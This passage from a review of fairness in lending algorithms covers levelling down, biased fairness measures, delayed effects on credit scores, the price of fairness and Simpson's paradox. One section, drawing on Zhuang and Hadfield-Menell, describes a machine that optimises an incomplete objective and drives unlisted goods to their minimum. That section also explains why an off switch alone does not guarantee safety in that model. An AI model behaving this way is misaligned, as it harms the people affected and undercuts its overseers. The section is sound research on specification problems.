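To see what training does, Hu and Chen start with ε at zero, loosen it step by step and track each person's position relative to the boundary. Reversing these steps shows the effect of tightening. Over short ranges of ε, nobody's decision changes, but the learner's loss still rises as ε falls because the requirement distorts the weights. Tightening the requirement within such a range therefore makes the learner worse off without making any applicant better off. At certain values of ε, which they call breakpoints, somebody crosses the boundary. If tightening moves that person from acceptance to refusal, that person's group loses, the other group gains nothing, and the learner's loss rises. A series of such steps can lower the welfare of both groups.

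Hu and Chen tested this on Adult, a census dataset that researchers often use to predict income. The welfare of men and women rose and fell irregularly as ε changed. Some stricter settings made somebody worse off than looser ones did and made nobody better off, so a decision-maker who always prefers the "fairer" classifier violates the Pareto principle, a basic rule of welfare economics. This shows that tightening can do harm, but not that it typically does. The result also assumes that everybody benefits from being accepted, even a borrower who later defaults, and it covers only one round of decisions. If defaulting on a loan does lasting damage, a group may be better off with fewer loans.

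Widely used software produces the more ordinary pattern, in which one group gains and the other loses. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory example of Fairlearn, a fairness toolkit, under three requirements, and an example from IBM's AI Fairness 360. Each time, the gap narrowed because the lower group's rate rose and the higher group's rate fell. The pattern looks worse in image classification, where, according to Mittelstadt and colleagues, Zietlow and colleagues found that most fairness methods narrowed the gap in true positive rates by lowering every group's average rate. Developers can easily overlook such losses because they usually report the difference between groups without each group's rate.

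### The levelling-down objection

Levelling down means reaching equality by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers can start by classifying more Black patients in borderline cases as high risk, which leads to some unnecessary scans but catches more cancers. Once further changes of this kind would reduce accuracy too much, the developers can still close any remaining gap by reclassifying some white patients as low risk.

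To use invented numbers, suppose the changes for Black patients raise the share of their future cancers detected from 60 to 70 per cent, while the share among white patients is 80 per cent. Lowering the rate for white patients to 70 per cent would miss another 100 of every 1,000 future cancers among them without detecting any more among Black patients.

Some losses to a better-off group help others. If a clinic can afford only a fixed number of scans, a scan withheld from one patient can go to another. Mittelstadt and colleagues also accept cuts to an entrenched advantage that would be too expensive to extend to everyone, such as the budgets of prestigious men's sports programmes at American colleges. Accurate predictions are usually not scarce in this way, since detecting cancer in a white patient does not make it harder to detect in a Black patient.

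Philosophers have long debated whether levelling down has any merit. In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1995) distinguishes two kinds of egalitarian. Telic egalitarians believe it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. Deontic egalitarians want equality for some other moral reason, typically because they think an unequal distribution is unjust. Taken alone, the telic principle, like a difference measure, gives no reason to prefer a world where everybody is equally well off to one where everybody is equally badly off.

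The levelling-down objection targets the telic view, which holds that equality is good in itself. Temkin illustrates it in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* with a world in which half the population is blind. Blinding the other half would make that world more equal, so on the telic view it would be an improvement in at least one respect, although it would benefit nobody. Many people find that conclusion abominable and infer that equality is valuable only for its effects.

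Egalitarians can reply that they care about more than equality. Parfit calls people who value both equality and total benefit pluralists, and compares a population in which everybody is at 150 with one in which half are at 199 and half at 200. Somebody who cared only about equality would choose 150 for all. Most pluralists would accept the slight inequality for the much larger benefit, and they can likewise condemn blinding the sighted as far worse overall. Parfit (2012) later argues that this reply is not enough, because a moral theory can imply the right overall verdict and still be wrong about which facts make an outcome better.

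Temkin holds that undeserved inequality is unfair, so a world without it is better in that one respect, however terrible it is in others. The critics find this claim abominable. They assume that one situation cannot be better than another in any respect unless it is better for somebody. Temkin argues that this assumption fails in cases unrelated to equality. A policy that uses up natural resources may change who is born, so that future people have poor but worthwhile lives. Those people would not have existed under a more careful policy, so the policy is worse for none of them, yet the outcome seems worse. Temkin also appeals to proportional justice, the idea that people should fare as well as they deserve. It seems bad if wrongdoers prosper more than good people, even if nobody suffers because of it.

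This disagreement matters less for the design of a lending or screening policy than it might seem, because both sides agree that levelling down is normally bad overall. Hardly any philosopher holds a view on which it would make sense to minimise only the difference between groups. Mittelstadt and colleagues say that the field has adopted such a view by accident, which they call "strict egalitarianism by default". Adding a profit objective does not fully solve the problem, because a profit-maximising lender balances equality against profit, whereas a pluralist balances it against benefits to people, and profit tracks those benefits only where serving people is profitable.

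Whether people accept levelling down also depends on why it happens. Mittelstadt and colleagues discuss several legal disputes about it. After an order to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city of Jackson, Mississippi, closed them all, and the US Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971. Benton County, Oregon, had extended marriage to same-sex couples. When opponents sued, it suspended all marriage licences until the validity of the state's marriage law was settled. A measure of the difference between groups would be zero in both cases. But the pool closures kept Black residents excluded and signalled that the city would rather have no pools than shared ones. Gay and lesbian residents understood the suspension of marriage licences as a step in their favour. It was also temporary, and its purpose was to extend marriage to more people.

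### A gap that closes only in the data

A lender can also appear to close a gap without treating anybody differently. Measuring equal opportunity depends on predictions about refused applicants, and errors in those predictions can hide a real gap.

Suppose group B has 100 applicants, of whom 60 would repay. The bank accepts 30 of these 60 and refuses everyone else, so its true positive rate is 50 per cent. Among the 70 people it refused, 30 would have repaid, but the bank's model predicts that only 10 would have. The bank therefore calculates a true positive rate of 30/40, or 75 per cent. If the rate in group A really is 75 per cent, the bank calculates no gap, although the true gap is 25 percentage points.

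Valdrighi and colleagues derive the size of this distortion. The calculated true positive rate is the real one multiplied by

$$1-\frac{r\,e}{p}$$

where $r$ is the share of the group refused, $e$ is the average error of the predictions for refused people (predicted minus actual repayment), and $p$ is the share of the group that the bank counts as able to repay. In the example, the model overlooks 20 people out of 100, so $re$ is −0.2. The bank counts 40 people out of 100 as able to repay, so $p$ is 0.4, and the factor is 1.5.

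The policy affects this distortion by deciding whom to refuse. An algorithm that learns to reduce the calculated gap may therefore refuse people whose repayment the model misjudges, which leaves the true gap unchanged. Similarly, a bank that compares qualifications only among its borrowers can make two groups look equally qualified by choosing equally safe borrowers from each, however far apart the groups are as a whole.

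Valdrighi and colleagues also give conditions that rule this out. For measures that compare the groups' qualifications or the accuracy of decisions, the true gap stays within a tolerance ω if the calculated gap is at most ω/2 and the distortion differs between the groups by at most ω/2. Equal opportunity requires stricter limits. To check these conditions, the bank must know how wrong its predictions are for people it refused. It can estimate this from past borrowers by giving more weight to those who resemble them. But this works only if the bank has sometimes accepted such people, so the method encourages it to approve some applicants it would otherwise refuse.

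### What the objective leaves out

Even if a fairness measure is well chosen and accurately calculated, the policy may harm both groups in ways that the specification leaves out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the objectives given to machines with contracts between people, which never cover every situation, and argue that the gaps are a fundamental problem, not merely the result of poor engineering.

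Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove what such gaps can lead to in a simple model with these assumptions:

- A person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each.
- The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum below which it cannot fall.
- A machine receives an objective that includes only some of the attributes and rises with each of them.
- The machine keeps improving the world by this objective until it approaches the highest attainable value.

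Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little, use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the objective includes, and score higher, so the world would not yet be in its final state.

Suppose a lender has ten staff hours a day to divide between assessing applications ($x$ hours) and helping borrowers who have fallen behind ($y$ hours). The true value of this work is $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$, but the objective rewards only assessment. Borrowers in both groups get the same amount of help, so a measure of the difference in help between the groups is zero however the hours are divided.

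| Hours on assessment | Hours on help | Objective, √x | True value, √x + √y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

The objective improves in every row of the table. The true value improves until the hours are evenly split and then declines, and the lender ends up worse off than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same pattern in a model of a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Whichever two of these the objective includes, total utility eventually falls below its starting point.

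Driving an omitted attribute to its minimum is not always harmful. If the law required the lender to spend at least three hours a day on help, the lender would end with seven hours of assessment and a true value of 4.38, which is better than at the start. The second theorem gives conditions under which optimisation leads to an arbitrarily bad outcome if the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, as happens when each extra unit of an attribute adds less value and takes more resources than the last.

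The model leaves out several things that matter for fairness. It assumes that the machine can cut an omitted good and use the freed resources to increase a measured one, but a lender may have no reason to do so if helping borrowers also brings in more repayments. The model also contains only one person, with fixed preferences, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave combining several people's preferences to future work. The theorem also does not apply directly to a fairness requirement, because it assumes an objective that rises with each included attribute, and a measure of the difference between two groups can stay at zero while both become worse off.

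In the example, the lender could remedy the problem by stopping early, ideally at five hours of each. But an off switch alone guarantees nothing in this model, because the machine might destroy a large amount of an omitted good for a tiny gain in a measured one. In the worst case, the only safe choice is to switch the machine off immediately.

Updating the objective works better if the machine never wastes resources. The designers include the attributes that matter most now, let the machine work for a while, then choose again. When the lender spends two hours on assessment and eight on help, a little more assessment is worth about twice as much as the same amount of help, so assessment belongs in the objective. When the lender spends five hours on each, a little more of either is worth the same, and the lender should stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure improves matters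 as long as the machine changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

They also consider a machine that keeps every omitted attribute at its starting level. Any gain in the objective is then a real gain, but the machine has to protect attributes that nobody has listed. Updating the objective has a similar weakness, since the designers must see what the current one neglects. For example, a lender could review its objective every month and never learn what happened to the people it turned away.

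## How fairness rules change the population they are applied to

A fairness rule can harm a group by accepting more of its members. Borrowers who default end up with worse credit scores, so a bank that lends more freely to a disadvantaged group to equalise acceptance rates may lower that group's scores. Later applicants from the group then look less creditworthy. Whether this happens depends on how loans and refusals change applicants, and researchers reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions about those changes.

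### What one round of lending does to scores

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, worked out the effect of a single round. In their model, an applicant with score $x$ repays with probability $\rho(x)$, which rises with the score. A repaid loan earns the bank $u_+$ and raises the borrower's score by $c_+$. A default brings the bank $u_-$ and changes the score by $c_-$, both negative. A refused applicant's score stays the same. The expected profit and the expected score change from one loan are

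$$u(x)=u_+\rho(x)+u_-(1-\rho(x)),\qquad d(x)=c_+\rho(x)+c_-(1-\rho(x))$$

Adding these up gives the bank's total utility $U$ and the change $m_j$ in the average score of group $j$:

$$U=\sum_j g_j\sum_x p_j(x)\,a_j(x)\,u(x),\qquad m_j=\sum_x p_j(x)\,a_j(x)\,d(x)$$

Here $g_j$ is the group's share of the population, $p_j(x)$ is the share of the group with score $x$, and $a_j(x)$ is the probability that the bank accepts such a person. The bank maximises $U$, and $m_j$ is a side effect.

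The bank and the borrower have different break-even points. Suppose repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and default removes 150. A loan then raises the borrower's expected score if the chance of repayment is above 150/225, or two-thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank expects a profit only when that chance is above four-fifths. Liu and colleagues assume that the bank's break-even point is the higher of the two, because a bank risks the whole loan to earn the interest. Under that assumption, a bank that only maximises profit never lowers a group's average score, because every loan it wants to make also raises the borrower's expected score.

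### The outcome curve

Liu and colleagues plot $m_j$ against the share of the group that the bank accepts, and call the result the outcome curve. The bank accepts the highest-scoring borrowers first, so each additional borrower adds less to $m_j$ than the one before. The curve rises from zero, peaks where the next borrower would neither gain nor lose on average, and then falls, possibly below zero. A policy causes active harm if the group's average score falls. It causes relative harm if the average ends up lower than it would under plain profit maximisation.

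In a small example, ten applicants come from group B. Two repay with probability 0.9, two with 0.7, two with 0.5 and four with 0.3. Repaying a loan raises an applicant's score by 75 and earns the bank 1, while defaulting lowers the score by 150 and costs the bank 4.

| Share of group B accepted | Bank's profit from group B | Change in group B's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | +10.5 |
| 40% | 0 | +12 |
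| 60% | −3 | +4.5 |
| 80% | −8 | −12 |
| 100% | −13 | −28.5 |

In group A, 80 per cent of applicants repay with probability 0.95 and the other 20 per cent with probability 0.5. Without a fairness rule, the bank accepts 80 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B. Demographic parity requires the bank to accept the same share of each group, and the most profitable share depends on the groups' sizes.

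| Size of group A | Common acceptance rate | Change in group B's average score | Compared with no rule (+10.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as group B | 40% | +12 | Improvement |
| Three times group B | 60% | +4.5 | Relative harm |
| Four times group B | 80% | −12 | Active harm |

Raising the common acceptance rate earns the bank money in group A and loses it money in group B. If group A is large enough, the gains outweigh the losses, and the bank lends to people in group B who will probably default. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that if group B's average score would fall at the acceptance rate the bank prefers for group A, demographic parity causes active harm whenever group B is a small enough part of the population.

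Equal opportunity does less harm in this example. With group A four times as large, the bank equalises the true positive rates at about 78 per cent by accepting 60 per cent of group B and roughly 70 per cent of group A. Group B's average rises by 4.5 points, which is relative harm but not active harm. Liu and colleagues give conditions under which equal opportunity avoids active harm where demographic parity causes it, but they also find settings where the reverse is true, so neither rule is safer in general.

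Equal opportunity can also make a bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would otherwise. Suppose three in ten members of group B repay with probability 0.95 and the rest with probability 0.05, while six in ten members of group A repay with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.7. A profit-maximising bank accepts 30 per cent of group B and 60 per cent of group A, which gives true positive rates of 89 per cent in group B and 66 per cent in group A. If the groups are the same size, the most profitable way to equalise these rates is to cut acceptances in group B to about 22 per cent. This can happen when repayment probabilities vary widely within the disadvantaged group.

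### The test on credit scores

Liu and colleagues used 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003, which range from 300 to 850, to see where real populations might fall on the curve. They compared white borrowers (population share 82 per cent) with Black borrowers (18 per cent), and counted anyone who fell at least 90 days behind on an account as having defaulted. The score changes were +75 and −150, as in the example above.

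When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers. Equal opportunity and plain profit maximisation both raised it, by similar amounts. When a default cost ten times as much, none of the three rules lowered it. At that ratio the bank needs a 10/11 chance of repayment to break even, so it lent cautiously even under demographic parity. The two runs used the same data and assumed score changes, and differed only in the bank's profit margin.

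Measurement error strengthens the case for fairness rules. If a bank systematically underestimates group B's scores, it lends too little to the group, well below the rate at the peak of the outcome curve. A fairness rule can then raise lending further before it harms the group.

Liu and colleagues also suggest maximising the disadvantaged group's average score directly, subject to a cap on lost profit, instead of comparing groups. In the worked example, the bank would accept 40 per cent of group B, which gives the group its largest gain and costs the bank 1 unit of profit. Demographic parity with the larger group A would cost the bank 9 units of profit on group B and lower the group's scores. To use the direct approach, the bank must know how a loan changes scores.

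### Acceptance can help or discourage

Liu and colleagues stop after one round, partly because economic conditions may matter more than lending decisions over longer periods. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2020) models repeated rounds. Each person is either qualified or unqualified, but the bank sees only a feature such as a credit score, which tends to be higher for qualified people. After each decision, the person becomes or remains qualified with a probability that depends on their present state, the decision and their group. The bank looks only one round ahead.

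The share of qualified people in a group, α, then changes from round to round as follows:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=g_1\,\alpha_t+g_0\,(1-\alpha_t)$$

Here $g_1$ is the chance that a qualified person stays qualified and $g_0$ is the chance that an unqualified person becomes qualified. Both are averages over acceptance and refusal, so they depend on the bank's threshold. The group is in equilibrium when α stops changing.

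Acceptance can raise or lower these chances. An accepted person may gain resources or confidence, which Zhang and colleagues call the "leg-up" effect. But someone who gets a loan or a job regardless of effort may stop trying, which they call "lack of motivation". The invented numbers below illustrate how much depends on which effect is stronger. A strict bank accepts 80 per cent of qualified people and 20 per cent of unqualified people, while a lenient one accepts 90 per cent and 40 per cent.

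| Chance of being qualified next round | Leg-up | Lack of motivation |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified and refused | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Unqualified and accepted | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Qualified and refused | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Qualified and accepted | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| **Long-run share qualified, strict bank** | **50%** | **50%** |
| **Long-run share qualified, lenient bank** | **65%** | **42.5%** |

In the leg-up column, 18 per cent of qualified people lose their qualification each round under the strict bank, and 18 per cent of unqualified people gain it, so the qualified share settles at half. Under the lenient bank, 14 per cent lose it and 26 per cent gain it. In the full model, the bank also adjusts its thresholds as the groups change, but the table leaves this out.

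A fairness rule typically makes the bank more lenient towards the disadvantaged group and stricter towards the other. Zhang and colleagues consider groups that respond differently to decisions but have the same distribution of features among qualified people, and the same among unqualified people. They prove that demographic parity and equal opportunity both narrow the long-run gap in qualification or leave it unchanged if the leg-up effect dominates, and widen it or leave it unchanged if lack of motivation dominates. The disadvantaged group never overtakes the other in either case.

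Zhang and colleagues checked this on eighteen randomly generated sets of transition probabilities, nine for each effect. Both rules widened the gap in all nine cases with lack of motivation. In one case, the gap was 18.5 percentage points with no rule, 21.1 with equal opportunity and 28.0 with demographic parity. Both rules narrowed the gap in all nine leg-up cases, though often only slightly. The largest gap shrank from 61.3 points to 48.7 under equal opportunity and 36.1 under demographic parity, while another shrank only from 18.2 to 17.7.

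Other results depend on the features the bank observes. Suppose the groups respond identically to decisions, but unqualified people in group B tend to have lower scores than unqualified people in group A. If the leg-up effect dominates and accepting a qualified person is profitable enough, equal opportunity narrows the gap in qualification rates, while demographic parity either narrows it or reverses it. If two groups with different feature distributions would have become equally qualified without a fairness rule, imposing either rule creates a gap between them.

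Zhang and colleagues simulated lending with the same 2003 credit data, assuming the leg-up effect. Black borrowers started with a repayment rate of 34 per cent and white borrowers with 76 per cent. When both groups responded to decisions in the same way, demographic parity generally brought their repayment rates close to equal. Equal opportunity did this only when most borrowers who could have repaid but were refused loans remained able to repay. When Black borrowers also responded less favourably to decisions, the gap in repayment rates grew.

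Some populations never settle. Zhang and colleagues used COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, to run a similar simulation of decisions about whether to jail someone. When jail made people less likely to reoffend, the reoffending rate swung back and forth for 29 per cent of the 125 sets of transition probabilities they tried. A high rate led to more jailing, which lowered the rate, which led to less jailing, and the rate rose again.

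Zhang and colleagues also look for more dependable remedies. If the leg-up effect dominates, a bank can raise qualification in both groups by lowering both thresholds while keeping the fairness requirement, though this reduces its immediate profit. If lack of motivation dominates, it should raise both thresholds instead. Directly increasing any of the transition probabilities, for instance by training borrowers or supporting people after a refusal, always raises the long-run share of qualified people.

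### When fairness also pays the lender

In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi and colleagues find conditions under which a fairer policy ends up better for the lender too, whereas the results so far treat fairness as reducing the bank's profit. The lender and the applicants choose a fairness weight from 0, where only the lender's loss counts, to 1, where only fairness counts. Each policy is then judged on the population it has produced. One weight dominates another if it lowers the lender's loss or the unfairness without raising the other.

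The mechanism is the same as in the first section's two-step loan, where a first loan that loses a little on average can pay off by leading to a profitable second one. A lender that ignores fairness misses this gain because it refuses applicants just below the break-even point. A small fairness weight makes the lender accept some of these applicants from the disadvantaged group. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that when fairness means a low rejection rate for the worse-off group, and accepting a break-even applicant is worth more to the lender later than refusing one, every weight below some positive level is dominated.

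The test used the 2003 credit data on white and Black applicants, who made up 88 and 12 per cent of the population. A default lowered an applicant's credit score by 150 points. When repayment raised it by 75 points, every weight below about 0.19 was dominated, and at that weight the threshold for Black applicants had dropped from about 655 to 580. The cut-off weight was 0.09 when repayment added 37.5 points and 0.27 when it added 150. The threshold for white applicants did not change.

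The gain disappeared when fairness meant equal rejection rates. That requirement also led the lender to refuse more white applicants, raising their threshold from about 600 to 700 when the fairness weight was near 0.4. White applicants were the large majority, so the lost business outweighed the gain, and the lender did best with no fairness weight.

"Better for both sides" here counts only the rejection rate on the applicants' side, not their scores. Lowering the threshold slightly does raise the scores of newly accepted applicants on average, because repayment adds 75 and default subtracts 150, so the expected change is positive whenever the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. Lowering it a lot may not raise them. The comparison also leaves out the lender's first-round losses, before scores have changed. These are tiny just below the break-even point but grow as the threshold falls,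 so a lender that adds up both rounds may prefer a smaller weight than the results suggest.

The lender can also gain because applicants become less likely to repay. Valdrighi and colleagues tested an extreme case in which a default lowered an applicant's score by 150 points and scores could never rise. As the fairness weight grew, the lender accepted more Black applicants who were likely to default, and their average chance of repayment fell. A lender that aimed for profit on its loans did no better than with a fairness weight of zero, but one that aimed to avoid wrong decisions did better, because it could correctly refuse the same people after they defaulted.

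A measure of equal opportunity can go wrong in a similar way. If a refusal lowers someone's score more than a default would, refusing more people now can reduce the number of qualified people the lender wrongly refuses later, because many of those it refused no longer qualify when it measures again.

### The price of fairness over one round and many

Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, measure how much profit a fairness requirement can cost. Their requirement is that the average scores of the two groups differ by no more than a set amount after the bank's decisions. The price of fairness is

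$$\max_{I}\left(1-\frac{\text{highest profit that meets the requirement}}{\text{highest profit without it}}\right)$$

where $I$ ranges over all the situations the model allows. A price of 0 means that fairness never costs anything, and a price near 1 means that in the worst situation the bank gives up almost all its profit.

Over a single round, the share of profit lost can come arbitrarily close to 1 as the permitted difference between the groups' average scores shrinks. The proof uses a case in which everybody in group A repays, while members of group B have slightly lower scores and repay just often enough for the bank to break even. The bank earns 1 when a loan is repaid and loses 1.1 when it isn't, and the borrower's score rises or falls by 1. Lending to all of group B therefore raises its average score by only about 0.05, while lending to all of group A raises its average by 1. If the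 averages may differ by at most 0.1, the bank can lend to only about 15 per cent of group A. Because all the bank's profit comes from group A, it loses roughly 85 per cent of its profit.

The bank is levelling down here, because it meets the requirement by keeping group A from improving. Jabbari and Wang show that the loss of profit can stay this large even if the two groups have almost identical scores. This is a worst case, in which nearly all the profit comes from the few people who differ. They also give conditions under which the loss is smaller, and in their experiments it fell to zero once the permitted difference was large enough.

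Jabbari and Wang sort applicants by whether a loan is expected to be profitable and whether it is expected to raise the applicant's score. With the numbers used by Liu and colleagues, a loan is expected to do both if the applicant's chance of repaying is above 0.8, and neither if it is below two-thirds. Between two-thirds and 0.8, a loan is expected to raise the applicant's score but lose money, and Jabbari and Wang call these applicants investment candidates. An investment policy lends to everyone above two-thirds in both groups. Their scores tend to climb until they reach the top of the scale. The bank then profits from everyone it lends to, and its early losses become negligible over a long enough period.

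This argument depends largely on the scale having a maximum. If group A starts at 90, group B starts at 70, and every repaid loan adds 2 points, both groups are at the maximum of 100 after 15 rounds and the gap is gone. Without a maximum, they would still be 20 points apart.

The two main theorems also rest on strong assumptions. The first requires a very low chance of default among everyone the policy lends to, below 1 per cent for typical values. At that level, a loan can lose money on average only if one default costs the bank more than it earns from 99 repaid loans, so there would be hardly any investment candidates. The second theorem allows more defaults, but it assumes that scores are updated only after several loans and that a loan raises every person's expected score. The last assumption excludes the borrowers whom demographic parity harms in the work of Liu and colleagues.

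In both theorems, the bank never lends to people for whom a loan would be unprofitable and harmful. Their scores therefore never change, and the fairness requirement must be loose enough to allow whatever gap this leaves. The low cost also depends on the bank being able to wait indefinitely. A bank that discounts future profits would give the early losses more weight.

Jabbari and Wang simulated a synthetic population of a million people over 100 rounds, relaxing one of the first theorem's assumptions. The investment policy reduced the gap and earned more than three alternatives: maximising immediate profit, keeping the gap small in every round, and forcing the expected gap to zero in every round. According to the appendix, borrowers lost 14 points for a default and gained 2 for a repayment. These figures are probably a misprint, since they would make a typical loan to group B harmful and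 contradict the result.

### Direct and delayed effects

An average score can change for several reasons, and a fairness rule controls only some of them. In *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, Lear and Zhang require both groups to gain the same total amount of qualification over the whole process, and split each group's gain into three parts.

Suppose credit scores below 600 drift down by 2 points a year without a loan, and scores above 600 drift up by 1. A score of 598 will fall to 594 after two years without a loan. If a loan in the first year instead raises the score by 3 points, the score reaches 601 and then drifts up to 602 in the second year.

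| Part of the gain | How to calculate it | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Change over two years with no loans | −4 |
| Direct | First-year change with the loan minus the change without it: 3 − (−2) | +5 |
| Delayed | Second-year drift from 601 minus the drift from 596: 1 − (−2) | +3 |
| Total | From 598 to 602 | +4 |

The spurious part would exist even if the bank refused everybody. Two groups can therefore diverge under a policy that benefits both equally. In the one-round model of Liu and colleagues, the spurious and delayed parts are zero because refused applicants do not change and there is no second round.

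Lear and Zhang tested this split in simulated lending. Training reduced the difference between the groups in the direct part much more than in the delayed part. The direct part is closely related to benefit fairness, which requires that people who would benefit equally from a loan have the same chance of getting one. Adding a penalty for violating benefit fairness reduced the direct difference further. The two goals can still conflict if one group has more people who would benefit, because treating equal cases equally then gives that group a larger total gain.

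Equal gains also preserve whatever lead one group had at the start. Lear and Zhang therefore offer a second version of their requirement that includes the initial difference, so that a group that starts behind has to gain more.

### What the disagreement rests on

The effect of a fairness rule depends heavily on what happens to the scores of people the bank refuses. Liu and colleagues leave these scores unchanged. They acknowledge that a refusal can lower a real credit score, but say the effect is small compared with that of a default. In their main credit-data experiments, Valdrighi and colleagues subtract 50 points after a refusal. This doesn't affect their comparison between policies, because people below the threshold stay below it either way, but it would change the conclusion about demographic parity. In the worked example with the larger group A, demographic parity lowered group B's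 average score by 12 points, while profit maximisation raised it by 10.5. If each refusal also lowered the applicant's score by 50 points, and the bank made the same loans under each policy as before, group B's average would fall by 22 points under demographic parity and by 29.5 under profit maximisation, so the group would be better off with the fairness rule than without it.

The right assumption probably differs between fields. Valdrighi and colleagues give the example of a medical treatment that helps some patients and harms none, while untreated patients get worse. Accepting more patients then can't lower a group's average health, so the outcome curve never turns down. The danger that Liu and colleagues describe applies to decisions where a failed acceptance does damage, as a loan default does.

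The studies also measure different things, so some of their disagreement is only apparent. Liu and colleagues measure average scores after one round, while Zhang and colleagues measure the share of qualified people in the long run. Valdrighi and colleagues compare rejection rates and the lender's losses after one change in the population, and Jabbari and Wang measure how much profit a bank gives up. Studies could correctly find that the same lower threshold reduces rejections, raises later profits and lowers the average score of the people it was meant to help.

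None of the studies observed how people respond to the decisions. Liu and colleagues chose the figures of +75 and −150, and Valdrighi and colleagues varied the first. Zhang and colleagues support the leg-up effect with research on group lending in which training and leadership improved repayment, but that evidence is more about training than about being accepted. The models also leave out people who stop applying because they think the system is unfair.

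The mathematical results are therefore more reliable than any forecast drawn from them. They show that a fairness rule can lower a group's scores, and that a fairer policy can sometimes benefit the lender too, but not how often either happens. Zhang and colleagues say that transition probabilities can be extremely hard to measure in practice, and that a minor change in them can sometimes alter the conclusion.

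## How adding up over time changes what counts as fair

A lender that gives two groups equal chances every year can still give them very different chances over a decade. When D'Amour and colleagues simulated lending over many steps, a lender that equalised the two groups' true positive rates at every step did not end up with equal rates over the whole run, as co-author Srinivasan explains.

This is an example of a statistical effect called Simpson's paradox. Suppose a lender accepts 50 per cent of qualified applicants in year 1 and 90 per cent in year 2, regardless of group.

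| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A: qualified applicants accepted | 50 of 100 (50%) | 9 of 10 (90%) | 59 of 110 (54%) |
| Group B: qualified applicants accepted | 5 of 10 (50%) | 90 of 100 (90%) | 95 of 110 (86%) |

A group's overall rate is an average of the yearly rates, weighted by when its members applied:

$$\text{overall rate of group } g=\sum_t\frac{n_{g,t}}{N_g}\,r_t$$

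Here $n_{g,t}$ is the group's number of qualified applicants in year $t$, $N_g$ is its total over all years, and $r_t$ is the acceptance rate that both groups share in year $t$. The overall rates must match if $r_t$ never changes, or if both groups' qualified applicants are spread over the years in the same proportions. Neither condition is likely to hold when loans keep changing who is qualified.

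Whether the overall gap is unfair depends on why the lender became more generous, which the table doesn't show. If it relaxed its standards because borrowing became cheaper, group A was unlucky, and people who applied in the same year still had the same chance. If it relaxed them because most applicants now came from group B, it favoured group B even though the yearly rates were equal.

Equal overall acceptance rates can also hide large gaps within each year. Suppose each group has 100 qualified applicants a year, and the lender accepts 90 per cent of group A and 50 per cent of group B in year 1, then swaps the rates in year 2. Over the two years, both groups have an acceptance rate of 70 per cent, despite a 40-point gap in each year.

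### Adding up gaps or adding up loans

Several methods for long-term fairness calculate the gap between groups at each step and then add up the gaps. Xu and colleagues show that this sum can miss a large disparity. In their example, a bank has one blue and 100 red applicants and rejects them all. At the next step, it has 100 blue applicants and one red applicant and accepts them all. The gap in acceptance rates is zero at both steps, so the sum is zero, but overall the bank has accepted 100 of 101 blue applicants and 1 of 101 red applicants.

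Xu and colleagues propose adding up first and dividing afterwards. Their long-term benefit rate for group $g$ under policy π is

$$\frac{\eta_g^S(\pi)}{\eta_g^D(\pi)}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^tS_{g,t}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^tD_{g,t}\right]}$$

The supply $S_{g,t}$ is what the group receives at step $t$, such as the number of loans, and the demand $D_{g,t}$ is what it could have received, such as the number of applications. In the version that extends equal opportunity over time, supply counts loans to applicants who would repay, and demand counts all applicants who would repay. The bias of a policy is the highest group benefit rate minus the lowest. In the example, without discounting, the bias is 100/101 − 1/101, or about 0.98.

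Adding up gaps has another odd consequence. Suppose the bank makes its only loan to a red applicant at the first step, when 100 red people apply, and not at the second, when one does.

| | Red loan at the second step | Red loan at the first step |
|---|---|---|
| Blue applicants accepted | 0 of 1, then 100 of 100 | 0 of 1, then 100 of 100 |
| Red applicants accepted | 0 of 100, then 1 of 1 | 1 of 100, then 0 of 1 |
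| Gap at each step (blue minus red) | 0, then 0 | −0.01, then 1 |
| Sum of the gaps | 0 | 0.99 |
| Sum of the squared gaps | 0 | 1.0001 |
| Bias by the benefit rate | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The red group gets one loan either way, but a bank that minimises the sum of the gaps will save that loan for the second step, because one approval raises the group's approval rate by 100 percentage points when one person applies and by only 1 point when 100 people do. Xu and colleagues call this temporal discrimination, because members of the same group count for more or less depending on when they apply. (The paper misprints one of the fractions in this example and names the wrong step as the favoured one.)

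The benefit rate removes the problem only if the discount factor γ is 1. With a lower γ, a later loan adds less to a group's supply than a loan today, so when people apply matters again. Xu and colleagues leave discounting out of the example and the fairness measures for their experiments.

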